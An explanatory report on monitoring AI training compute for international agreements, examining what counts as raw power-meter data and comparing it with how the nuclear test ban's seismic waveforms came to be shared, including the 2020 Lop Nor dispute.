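# What counts as raw data when monitoring AI training and compute use

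## What monitoring has to show and what raw data means

Monitoring AI computing means gathering records about the specialized chips that build and run AI models, so that one party can check what another does with them. Governments would need it to check compliance with an agreement that, for example, limits the size of the models anyone may train or requires safety tests before a large model is widely used. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have worked out in some detail how states could check one. Most of them start from the chips, because people can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, whereas a large computing site takes up land and draws a great deal of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also notes that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

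The operator is the company or state that runs the monitored chips. The verifier is the party that checks whether the operator keeps to the agreement. In many proposals, the verifier is an inspectorate that examines the evidence and tells everyone else what it found. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, every member state can receive the seismic recordings and have its own experts draw conclusions from them. Whether AI computing could be monitored in a similar way depends on what a verifier has to find out and which records would let states that distrust one another find it out separately.

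### The questions a verifier asks

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Most are GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100 and the newer GB200, which were originally designed for graphics. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, by running examples through the model and correcting it. Inference, or serving, is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Computation for both is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

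A verifier may first want to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Owners are easier to find than sites, and Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to a company. The 15% is a minimum, since the institute looked only for large sites and used public sources.

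A chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a model, serving one, or doing something unrelated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation. Monitoring also has to account for the amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier checks the entries. The operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

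All of this presupposes a declaration, the operator's own statement of its chips and their work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the verifier's task into four claims about it:

- the declared work took place as described;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- the declared chips did no other large job;
- no large cluster of chips went undeclared.

If all four claims are true, a large violation can have occurred only as the sum of small ones spread across several claims. An operator who wants to cheat will target the claim the verifier checks least well, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check. A seismic network has a narrower job because it looks for one kind of event. No single record of AI computing is enough to check all four claims, and a record that is good evidence about one may be useless for another.

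### One training step

To train a model, chips repeat one short cycle a few hundred thousand times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides the cycle on a single chip into three parts. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model to get its outputs. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for each parameter, which is how much the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. In the update, it shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.

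Training on many chips adds a fourth part, between calculating the gradients and updating the parameters. Jia's *Automated Approaches to Accelerate Machine Learning* describes the basic arrangement, in which each chip or group of chips calculates gradients for its own share of the batch. The chips then exchange and average these gradients before updating the parameters, so every chip has to wait for the slowest one. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) explains that because this exchange happens at every step, training has normally required chips that sit close together on very fast links. The paper's work, done at Google DeepMind, aims to loosen that requirement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes as a precaution that training spread over many sites will soon lose little efficiency,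 in which case a verifier has to watch small data centers as well as large ones.

Power draw rises and falls with the training cycle because chips use a lot of power while they calculate and little while they exchange gradients. The calculating phase takes 55% to 80% of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Chips in large clusters run in lockstep, so their power swings add up. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the load falls by 80% to 95% within a fraction of a second at the end of a step.

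Estimates of how long a training step lasts vary. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulate steps of about one second in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives one to ten seconds for H100 chips. A rough calculation favors the upper end for the biggest runs. Hugging Face reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on 14 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in batches of about 60 million, or about 230,000 steps. If the run took a month, each step would take about eleven seconds. The difference matters because a slow meter can follow the cycle of long steps but not short ones.

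Inference has no comparable rhythm. Requests arrive at irregular times and the serving software reshuffles its batch at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues model the power draw as spread across a broad range of frequencies. They assumed this in their simulation and did not measure it at a working data center. Training may not show the rhythm either, because operators have their own reasons to smooth out power swings that can damage equipment or disturb the grid.

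### Counting operations against a threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can set it as a total, in FLOP, or as a speed, in FLOP per second. A verifier can check a speed limit by estimating what a cluster could do from the number and type of its chips, but checking a total requires records of what the cluster did over time.

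Take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time needed to reach the threshold is

10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. The rate is realistic: Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 3.9 × 10^14 operations a second per chip while the company trained its largest model on 32,000 of them. A cluster of that size would need about three months. Newer chips shorten the wait. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips, each of which does roughly 2.4 times the work of an H100. If 4 × 10^14 is a fair figure for the H100, that site could pass the threshold in a little over two weeks.

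President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the US government any training run that used more than 10^26 operations in total. It also called for reports on clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but 10^26 is still used as a reference point. The EU's AI Act sets its own threshold at 10^25 operations.

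Even an honest count of operations depends on whether it includes repeated work. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Hugging Face distinguishes the operations the hardware performs from those the model strictly requires, which exclude this repeated work. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the total. A run that requires 8 × 10^25 operations then performs almost 1.07 × 10^26. Whether it exceeds the threshold depends on which figure the agreement counts, so two states with identical records could disagree.

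### One inspectorate, or the same data for everyone

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, which leaves open who does the assessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its members and reports its conclusions. Baker and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly through their own national institutions. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, states judge compliance themselves using a common pool of data. The treaty has not entered into force, but its International Monitoring System and International Data Centre already operate provisionally, according to the treaty's organization, the CTBTO (2025). *The Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification* (2025) describes how national data centers let each state analyze the recordings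 for itself.

A single inspectorate can examine secrets that no state would show its rivals, and small states do not need their own laboratories. But a state that doubts the inspectorate's finding cannot repeat the work. The inspectorate is then a trusted intermediary, meaning a person, body or device whose handling of the data others must accept because they cannot redo it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that it is hard to find a third party everyone trusts with such audits. Sharing the data with states would reduce the need for one, provided the data reach them in a form they can still analyze themselves.

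### Where a record begins

Every record, even a raw one, depends on somebody's choices about which sensor to use, where to put it and how often to take a reading.

Meta's power figures are processed several times before anyone sees them. Ardestani and colleagues explain that a metering circuit inside each rack's power supply samples voltage and current and calculates power from them. It sends a value to a small processor every 100 milliseconds. The processor averages these values over a running one-second window, and monitoring software collects an average every few seconds and writes it to a log. Meta's engineers compared the logged figures with measurements from an oscilloscope on a rack's input and from sensors on the panels that feed several racks, and found that the power supplies consistently overstated the draw. To correct for this, they now use the 70th percentile of each minute's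 readings.

Such a log is good enough for Meta, which wants to load its circuits fully without tripping breakers. But a verifier looking for one-second training steps would find almost no trace of them, because averaging a one-second cycle over one second produces a flat line. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues needed a meter that samples at least twice a second and averages over no more than half a second. A ten-second cycle could still show up in Meta's log.

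Measuring closer to the chip gives more detail and involves new choices. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of one chip and took about 200,000 samples a second. The probe registers changes in current but does not measure voltage, so the recording does not give power. The set-up also had no filter to remove fluctuations above about 100,000 cycles a second, so these appear in the recording as slower fluctuations that never occurred. At 16 bits a sample, one chip produces about 35 gigabytes a day and a cluster of 100,000 chips about 3.5 petabytes, so a working scheme would probably have to reduce the data before sending them to every government.

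Earth scientists grade their data by how much it has been processed. NASA numbers its satellite products this way, and the scale applies fairly well to power meter readings.

| Level | Satellite data | A comparable power record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Instrument data at full resolution, free of transmission errors | The stream of voltage and current samples |
| 1A | The same data with times and calibration figures attached but not applied | Samples with times, the meter's position and its calibration |
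| 1B | Data converted into the sensor's physical units | Watts, sample by sample |
| 2 | A derived quantity at the original resolution | The rhythm of the load at one rack |
| 3 | Quantities on a regular grid of space and time | Average power per rack and minute |
| 4 | Results of models or combined analysis | An estimate of total FLOP |

Level 1A data comes with its calibration attached but not yet applied, so a scientist who distrusts the calibration can substitute another. AI verification has no such scale of processing levels, and writers use "raw" loosely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that fingerprints the traffic between a cluster and the outside world, and calls the result "raw evidence of compute use". A fingerprint is already the product of a calculation, so it is raw only in relation to the checks that come after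 it.

### A working definition and its tests

Raw data are records early enough in the chain from sensor to conclusion that the receiver can redo every later step. What counts as raw depends on the conclusion in dispute. Meta's log may be raw enough for a dispute over a site's monthly electricity use, as long as it comes with the correction for overstated readings. The same log comes too late in the chain to check a claim that a certain rack spent Tuesday training a model. Filters and summaries differ in how much information they remove and in whom they require others to trust.

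Independent analysis is analysis by a party that has its own methods and can reach and defend a different conclusion, so it requires more than the ability to redo the steps. The receiver must also be able to authenticate the data, which means confirming that they came from a given sensor and that nobody altered them on the way. Without authentication, others can always dismiss a state's unwelcome conclusion by claiming that its copy is wrong, and a reassuring conclusion may rest on forged data.

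A record can be incomplete even when every surviving entry is genuine. In the example above, one missing day could hide up to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.5% of the threshold. Kimpson's experiments show that missing data can be easier to notice than false data. He used reference recordings of known, permitted work, against which a monitor compares later readings. When he left the idle state out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, which made the fault obvious. When the reference was corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training and raise no alarm on permitted work. A receiver therefore needs evidence of how the reference was made as well as a copy of it.

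The receiver must also be able to interpret the record, which is hard without knowing how the hardware was configured. In Meta's planning figures, a GB200 with a power limit of 960 watts does 2.4 times the work of an H100, and one with a limit of 1,200 watts does 2.5 times. Raising the limit by a quarter therefore adds only about 4% more computation. An analyst who knew only the first figure and scaled it in proportion to power would overestimate the second by a fifth. The receiver needs to know the chip type, power limit and software, and the operator being monitored holds much of that information. Telemetry, the readings a machine reports about its own state, is harder still to interpret because the operator may control the source of the readings as well as their explanation.

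The remaining test is whether the owner can safely release the record. Baker and colleagues separate declarations about owning chips from declarations about using them. Declarations of ownership mostly reveal where data centers are and how large they are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Declarations of use would contain model parameters and training methods, which a rival could use directly. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that even location or computing capacity can reveal something of strategic value. The number of recipients matters too. An operator might let one inspector read a file under guard but refuse to send it to the governments of all its competitors, as an arrangement modeled on the test ban requires.

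## How seismic waveforms came to be shared whole

The nuclear test ban's monitoring system has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to CTBTO (2026). Some sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and others record vibrations in the ground, the oceans or the atmosphere. The seismic stations matter most for detecting hidden tests, which would probably take place underground. Each station produces a waveform, a long series of numbers that records the motion of the ground at one spot. For the first ten years or so, the experts who designed the system planned for governments to exchange only short summaries of these recordings.

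### From the ground to Vienna

Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) follow the data from the sensor onward in *CTBTO*, a handbook chapter written mostly by the treaty organization's staff. A seismometer in a vault or borehole measures ground movement, usually in three directions at right angles. A recorder turns the measurements into numbers and stamps them with the time. The rules require at least 40 readings a second, a clock accurate to ten milliseconds, and an even response to vibrations between 0.02 and 16 cycles a second.

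These choices already limit the record. Nobody can recover a vibration of 30 cycles a second from 40 readings a second. But the data has had very little other processing at this stage. The station sends counts, the whole numbers the recorder produces, and the International Data Centre in Vienna can order a calibration remotely. On NASA's scale of processing levels, a seismic waveform is at about level 1A.

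Before the data leave the station, a tamper-resistant device signs them with a private key, a secret number that stays inside the device. Anyone with the matching public key can authenticate the data. In the newer of the two transmission formats, each channel and each packet of a few seconds has its own signature. The packets also have sequence numbers, so a receiver can tell when one is missing. A signature can't show that the seismometer was undisturbed, so stations also report whether the door or lid of the vault is open.

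Most data then travel by satellite. Some host countries instead collect recordings from several stations at a central point and pass them on, as the treaty allows. The host could delay or drop packets, but it couldn't alter them unnoticed, because each station signs its data before sending them.

Stations must deliver at least 98% of their data, and 97% within five minutes. A station that just meets the first requirement could lose about a week of recordings a year. This is tolerable for a seismic network because a state hoping to use the gap would need several stations, some of them abroad, to fail at once.

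Only the 50 primary stations send data continuously. The 120 auxiliary stations keep their recordings until the data center requests them, normally after the primary stations have detected something. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* puts the whole network's traffic at a little over 30 gigabytes a day, including both the data sent to Vienna and the data sent back out to governments. That is less than the 35 gigabytes a day that Kimpson's probe would collect from one AI chip.

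### What the treaty gives each state

The data center stores the incoming waveforms, then processes them. Coyne and colleagues describe how software marks gaps and spikes, filters out noise and combines the signals from each array, a group of seismometers spread over several kilometers. The software looks for moments when the short-term average of the signal jumps above the long-term average. Other programs work out which detections at different stations belong to the same event and where it happened. Analysts then correct the software's mistakes and add events that it missed.

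| What a state can receive | When | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Waveforms from primary stations | Close to real time | Sampling, digitizing and signing |
| Automatic event lists | About one, four and six hours after an event | Filtering, detection, grouping and location by software |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Within two days (the target in 2012 was ten) | Correction and additions by analysts |

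The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* entitles every member state to "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all the monitoring data, "raw or processed". The data center must also supply its lists and bulletins free of charge. One of these bulletins screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear, using criteria that the member states have approved. The main test compares the magnitude of the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with the magnitude of those that travel along its surface. When an explosion and an earthquake produce equally strong interior waves, the explosion produces weaker surface waves.

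The data center's products are "without prejudice to final judgements", which the Protocol leaves to the states. A government can ask the data center to do a special study of an event or to apply the government's own screening criteria to the standard bulletins. The result of that screening counts as the government's product, not the data center's.

States with equal access to the data are not equally able to use it. According to the CTBTO, the network links its stations to more than 100 national data centers and tsunami warning centers, while 187 states have signed the treaty. The organization offers ready-made software and training to states that lack staff or equipment. A country that relies on this help still depends on the organization for many of its methods, even though it has its own copy of the data.

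### Summaries first, waveforms on request

States were arguing about seismic evidence long before they had a common record. In September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier under the Nevada desert. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission said the signal had been detected no more than 400 kilometers away. Scientists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometers because of a recording from Alaska. Only someone with that recording could have known that it contained numerous signals of similar size within a single day, which made the new figure doubtful too.

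Experts met in Geneva the following summer and considered a network of 160 to 170 stations, which was never built. They disagreed about how many ambiguous events of five kilotons or more it would leave for inspectors each year, with estimates ranging from 20 (the Soviet figure) to 100 (the American one).

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, appointed by governments, to design an international exchange of seismic data. Console, who represented Italy, describes the plan the group adopted in 1978. Analysts at each station would read the day's seismograms by eye and note a few parameters for each signal, such as its arrival time, amplitude and wave type. National centers would send these parameters, called Level I data, by telex over the weather services' network. Stations would send the waveforms, called Level II data, only when somebody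 asked about a particular event.

Telex made this division hard to avoid because it carried about 80 bits a second. A station that takes 40 readings a second in each of three directions produces 432,000 readings an hour. At 20 bits each, those readings would have taken 30 hours to send.

A government that received only Level I data from another country's station had to rely on the station analyst's judgment. It could use the data to recalculate where an event had happened, so they were raw enough for a dispute about location. But it could not search for a weak signal that the analyst had missed, or check whether the analyst had measured the right part of the wave. In a dispute over a test, that analyst might work for the accused state.

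The experts' third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984) kept the two levels and required a government-authorized facility to make each request for waveforms through an international center. It cited practical obstacles: many stations still made analog recordings, extracting even the Level I parameters was heavy work, and communications varied from country to country. But it also described national trials in which digital waveforms were sent quickly, with no particular limit on their amount, and it found that waveforms gave better estimates of an event's location and depth. Depth helps distinguish earthquakes from explosions, because many earthquakes begin far deeper than any drill can reach.

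### Three tests and a Soviet proposal

In the group's first large test, in 1984, participants exchanged only Level I data. In August 1986 the Soviet Union submitted to the conference a proposal on exchanging Level II data, and in 1987 the group agreed to run a second large test that would include waveforms. The experts adopted their reports by consensus, so a plan that the Soviet Union opposed would probably have failed.

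That second test ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 and gathered 42 consecutive days of data. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reports that 34 countries took part with 60 stations, 12 of them arrays. The stations reported about 65,000 signals, and 27 of the countries sent more than 80,000 waveform segments. National centers calculated about 5,000 event locations from their own data. Experimental data centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analyzed the international data and compared their event lists every day.

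The waveforms considerably improved those lists, especially the depth estimates. Analysts found several hundred additional signals in recordings they had specially requested. If stations had exchanged only Level I data, no one outside the station would have found those signals.

The four centers still did not get the same results. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centers' reports, and 60% appeared in at least three. The centers had worked under time pressure with new procedures, and about a fifth of the reported signals had arrived late, so some of the disagreement came from the test itself. But the results are a warning for any scheme that relies on shared data to resolve disputes, because competent teams can reach different results from the same data even when politics plays no part.

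A third test began full operation on 1 January 1995, with a single international center in Arlington, Virginia, collecting data in real time. After a year, 45 countries were contributing data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations, fewer than the 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations the planners had hoped for, according to *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a paper from the Norwegian seismological organization NORSAR. Recruiting countries had taken longer than expected, coverage was uneven, and the authentication procedures still needed work. But the test showed that one center could store and analyze the expected volume of data every day and distribute the results.

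Negotiators finished the treaty in 1996, while the test was still running, and its Protocol required the primary stations to send continuous data. The Virginia center operated until February 2000 and listed 99,212 events, by Console's count. Its software then moved to Vienna.

The technical and political reasons for this change are hard to separate. Digital recorders and satellite links removed the practical case for sending summaries. National centers sent about 500 megabytes during the entire 1991 test, and the present network carries about 60 times as much every day. But the experts had known about the scientific value of waveforms since at least 1984, and that knowledge alone had not changed the plan. The Soviet proposal came five years before the test that demonstrated the benefits on a large scale. Most likely, politics made the 1991 test possible, and testing then showed negotiators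 that a full exchange would work. The group also had long mandates and considerable freedom to run its own affairs, so it could try again as equipment improved.

### Who may use the recordings

The right of access belongs to governments. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022) explains that the state hosting a station owns its data. Other member states may use the data, but the treaty requires them to keep confidential anything they receive in confidence, so generally only the host can make a recording public. Some hosts do so, including Australia, Britain and the United States, which have published the data from all the underwater-sound stations on their territory since 2014.

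Scientists outside the system can apply for the rest under the terms in CTBTO's *vDec*. They must describe their project and sign a confidentiality contract. They receive only the data the project needs, for a limited area and period, and may not pass them on or publish them raw. A scientist who disputes an official finding can therefore publish the conclusion but not the recordings behind it, and any reader who wants to check the work must sign a contract too. The service covers only archived data, so it is of little use in the first hours after a suspicious event.

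Analysts also need to be able to work without fear. China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who studied underground nuclear tests, on spying charges since November 2024, according to his supporters and a US senator (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026, *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*).

Stations sometimes stop sending data. A tsunami knocked out one underwater-sound station in 2010, and it stayed offline until 2014. By 2022, half the sensors at another station, in the Indian Ocean, had sent no data for many years. *The Hydroacoustic Network* mentions logistical and political barriers to repairing them. CTBTO lists more ordinary causes, such as power cuts and rodents that eat the cables.

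### The dispute over 22 June 2020

A recent US accusation against China has strained these arrangements. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that DiNanno said China had used decoupling, setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

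The same day, the CTBTO responded that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date in question, and that closer analysis had not changed this. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, so the statement did not rule out a smaller one.

On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details that others could check. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC, which Yeaw said came from China's Lop Nor test site, about 720 kilometers away. He said he saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

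Once the CTBTO had the exact time, it confirmed the same day that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. It gave coordinates for both and said it could not establish the cause with confidence from these data alone. Two days later NORSAR reported that it too had found a small signal from the region. The waves that compress the rock were strong compared with those that shear it, which fits an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

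In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026), who co-wrote the CTBTO handbook chapter, went back to the waveforms without knowing the claimed hour. Kitov used recordings of 76 past events in the region as templates, and software searched three days of data for signals of the same shape, including ones too faint for the standard detector. It found 30 likely events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin listed one. Most fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which Kitov took as a sign of mining and other industry. Kitov considered the event in the bulletin, of magnitude 3.87, too strong to be mistaken for a hidden test.

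This work depends on comparing the shapes of old and new waveforms, so nobody could have done it with Level I data. It does not clear China, however. No analyst has yet reviewed the 30 events. If Kitov's times are in UTC, as is usual in seismology, the American time of 09:18 also falls in the busiest part of the day, when a small explosion would be easiest to confuse with a quarry blast.

The location is uncertain as well. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, notes that the CTBTO's coordinates are well over a hundred kilometers from the test site. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from a German institute, places the event beneath the site and suggests that the second signal was the cavity collapsing after the explosion. A collapse would have to happen where the explosion did, but the coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometers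 apart. The third test aimed to locate events to within 1,000 square kilometers, the area of a circle with a radius of 18 kilometers. The error may well be much larger for events this weak, so the coordinates are evidence against a collapse but don't rule it out.

Estimates of the size of the explosion, if there was one, depend mostly on how well a cavity would have muffled it. The State Department's figure is 10 tons, assuming no cavity. SWP multiplies this by 20 to 40, the usual range for hard rock, and gets 200 to 400 tons. It considers the seismic evidence inconclusive but concludes that governments should take the accusation seriously. Satellite pictures have not helped much. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test that day, but anyone hiding a test would try not to leave any.

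The shared recordings narrowed the argument. Once the United States had named the minute, other parties could check the recordings from that minute, and they agreed that something had happened. They could also say that the United States was more certain than the seismic evidence justified. To conclude more, they would need a stronger signal or a different kind of evidence. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. The treaty provides other ways to check disputed events, including on-site inspection, but states can't use them until it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

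### Why governments can share waveforms

A seismic recording reveals little that a government wants to protect. It shows earthquakes, quarry blasts and mining, and an analyst can use it to estimate an explosion's yield, but it doesn't reveal the weapon's design. Several governments publish their stations' data, which suggests they see little risk, although the confidentiality rules show that some governments are more cautious.

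The physics needed to interpret the recording is public too. Seismologists everywhere use the same published tables of how long waves take to travel through the Earth. *The Hydroacoustic Network* prints 13 lines of code that download and plot the signal of North Korea's 2017 nuclear test, as recorded by stations at Wake Island in the Pacific. An analyst can interpret that plot without North Korea's help, whereas a data center's power recording is much harder to interpret without the operator's help.

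Other instruments can confirm or contradict a suspicious recording. Several of the treaty's closed stations are so close to open ones that the two should record almost identical waveforms. A host state that managed to forge its own station's data would still have to explain why its neighbors' stations recorded something different.

In seismic monitoring, the monitored party does not control the path of the signal. The wave from North Korea's 2017 nuclear test crossed about 4,300 kilometers of rock to Wake Island in 7 minutes and 25 seconds, and North Korea had no way to stop it once it left the test site. A state can muffle the signal at the source by setting off the explosion in a cavity, which is called decoupling. Liang cites a study by the US National Academies in which the strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. Kitov recalls that the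 Soviet Union once set off a nuclear explosion in a cavity and no seismic station outside the country detected it. But decoupling works best for small explosions and needs a suitable cavity. In a data center, by contrast, the operator usually owns the chips, the cables and the meters, and so controls most of the path from the computation to the record.

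## What each processing step asks others to trust

A power reading goes through several steps before it becomes a finding. People decide where to put the sensor and how often it records, choose which days and machines to report, and remove trade secrets. Software then reduces the remaining data to a few numbers, sorts them into categories and compares the result with the rules. A state that receives only the finding has to trust everyone who handled the data earlier, and it can no longer test some objections to the finding.

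| Step | What disappears | An objection nobody can test afterwards | Whom others must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and placing the sensor | Everything the sensor cannot register | The work left its traces elsewhere | Whoever chose and installed the sensor |
| Sampling and averaging | Changes faster than the recording interval | The averages hide a rhythm | Whoever set the meter |
| Selecting periods or machines | All other days and racks | The violation happened there | Whoever made the selection |
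| Removing sensitive fields | Context, such as job names and power limits | The missing fields were incriminating, not secret | Whoever removed them |
| Extracting features | The shape of the signal | Another feature would have exposed the training | Whoever decided which features matter |
| Classifying | How close the case was | Another threshold would change the label | Whoever set the threshold and chose the reference |
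| Issuing a verdict | Doubts, and the definitions behind the finding | The evidence does not support the finding | Everyone above, and whoever judged |

### Where the sensor sits

A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data center, but their readings include the cooling, the network equipment and the ordinary processors. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier must estimate how much power this other equipment uses and subtract it, which adds error. Metering each chip avoids most of the subtraction, but it may mean redesigning servers to fit thousands of sensors, one between each chip and its power supply. To dispute the subtraction, a state needs figures for the cooling and other equipment as well as the site total.

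A state could have every reading from a perfect power meter and still be unable to count a chip's operations without some other kind of record. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a chip's power as the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, plus an overhead. A chip uses 400 watts for its calculations whether it does 200 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each or 400 trillion at 1 picojoule each. The energy per operation depends on the number format and where the chip fetches its data, among other things, and the meter measures neither.

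Who owns the sensor also matters. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, notes that someone can fake or replay a chip's telemetry, while an outside probe can measure the chip's power without the operator's cooperation.

### Two workloads that become identical

Suppose one workload alternates between 900 and 500 watts, holding each level for half a second, while another draws a steady 700 watts.

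| Record | Alternating workload | Steady workload |
|---|---|---|
| Ten readings a second | Five of 900, then five of 500 | 700 throughout |
| Half-second averages, in step with the load | 900, 500, 900, 500 | 700, 700, 700, 700 |
| Half-second averages, starting a quarter of a second later | 700, 700, 700, 700 | 700, 700, 700, 700 |
| One instantaneous reading a second | Always 900, or always 500 | 700 throughout |
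| One-second averages | 700 throughout | 700 throughout |

Every full second contains half a second at each level, so its average is (900 + 500) ÷ 2 = 700 watts, wherever the second begins. An analyst receives the same column of 700s in both cases, so no program can tell the two cases apart from that data.

Half-second averages can fail too if they start at an unlucky moment, though with a real load the bad timing would not last long, because the length of training steps drifts. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, lengthening the averaging window from half a second to one second cut the detection rate from 94% to 32%. Taking one instantaneous reading a second makes the load look steady but at the wrong level, and an analyst would overestimate or underestimate the energy by 29%.

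One-second averages are common in practice. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) studied the power readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves. NVIDIA's documentation described the standard reading on its newer chips as a one-second average. The researchers tested more than 70 GPUs with a load that switched between high and low power, much like the alternating workload above. On the A100 and H100, they found that the readings covered only 25% of the running time. Readings for the same program on one A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The gap was a quirk of the product, not an attempt to hide anything, but a state holding only the log could not have known about the other 75%. The researchers found the gap because they could experiment on the chips and compare the readings with an external meter.

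### Choosing what to release

An operator can release an accurate record of 50 racks while breaking the rules on the other 950. The record is evidence about the rest if the 50 were chosen at random, but not if the operator chose them. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 racks are doing forbidden work and the records would reveal it. A random sample of 50 would include at least one of those 10 about 40% of the time. If 100 racks were involved, the figure would be above 99%. Random selection therefore works much better against the large violations that most proposals are concerned with than against small ones.

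Removing sensitive fields is harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether a deleted field held a trade secret or an inconvenient fact. Deletion may also fail to protect the secret. An operator could delete its model's size from a record but leave in the length of each training step. Kimpson and colleagues note that step length varies with model size, batch size and hardware, so a rival could still learn something about the model. An honest analyst, however, may need the deleted fields, such as a chip's power limit, to interpret the rest.

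### From a trace to a label

The detector that Kimpson and colleagues built reduces five minutes of power data to a single score. At 20 readings a second, the data starts as 6,000 numbers. The software cuts these into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of 23 rhythms in each frame, which leaves 828 numbers. It then looks for a rhythm that stays strong while drifting only slowly, and scores the best candidate. A score above about 0.91 counts as training.

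A state with all 828 numbers could apply its own rule about how fast a rhythm may drift. With only the score, it could still choose a different threshold, but with only the label, it could do neither. Some objections require the original 6,000 power readings. The 23 rhythms correspond to training steps of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so a state would need those readings to look for steps as long as the eleven seconds estimated for DeepSeek's run.

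Discarding data at this stage can still be sensible. Gargiulo recorded 930 five-second traces from one NVIDIA H200 chip, at ten million readings a second, and separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The patterns typical of AI work were mostly below 20,000 cycles a second. A meter needs only a little over 40,000 readings a second to capture them, about 1/250 of the data. But this finding is based on only 17 language models and 25 other workloads. If a new training method looked different only at higher frequencies, nobody could detect the difference from the reduced record.

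Classification needs a threshold, and Kimpson and colleagues set theirs so that permitted work would trigger a false alarm in 1% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, so an honest site would set off about three alarms daily, and somebody has to decide how many alarms justify an accusation. The researchers used simulated inference to set the threshold. A real verifier could use recordings of the site running no training, but if the operator supplies them, the verifier has to trust that they contain none.

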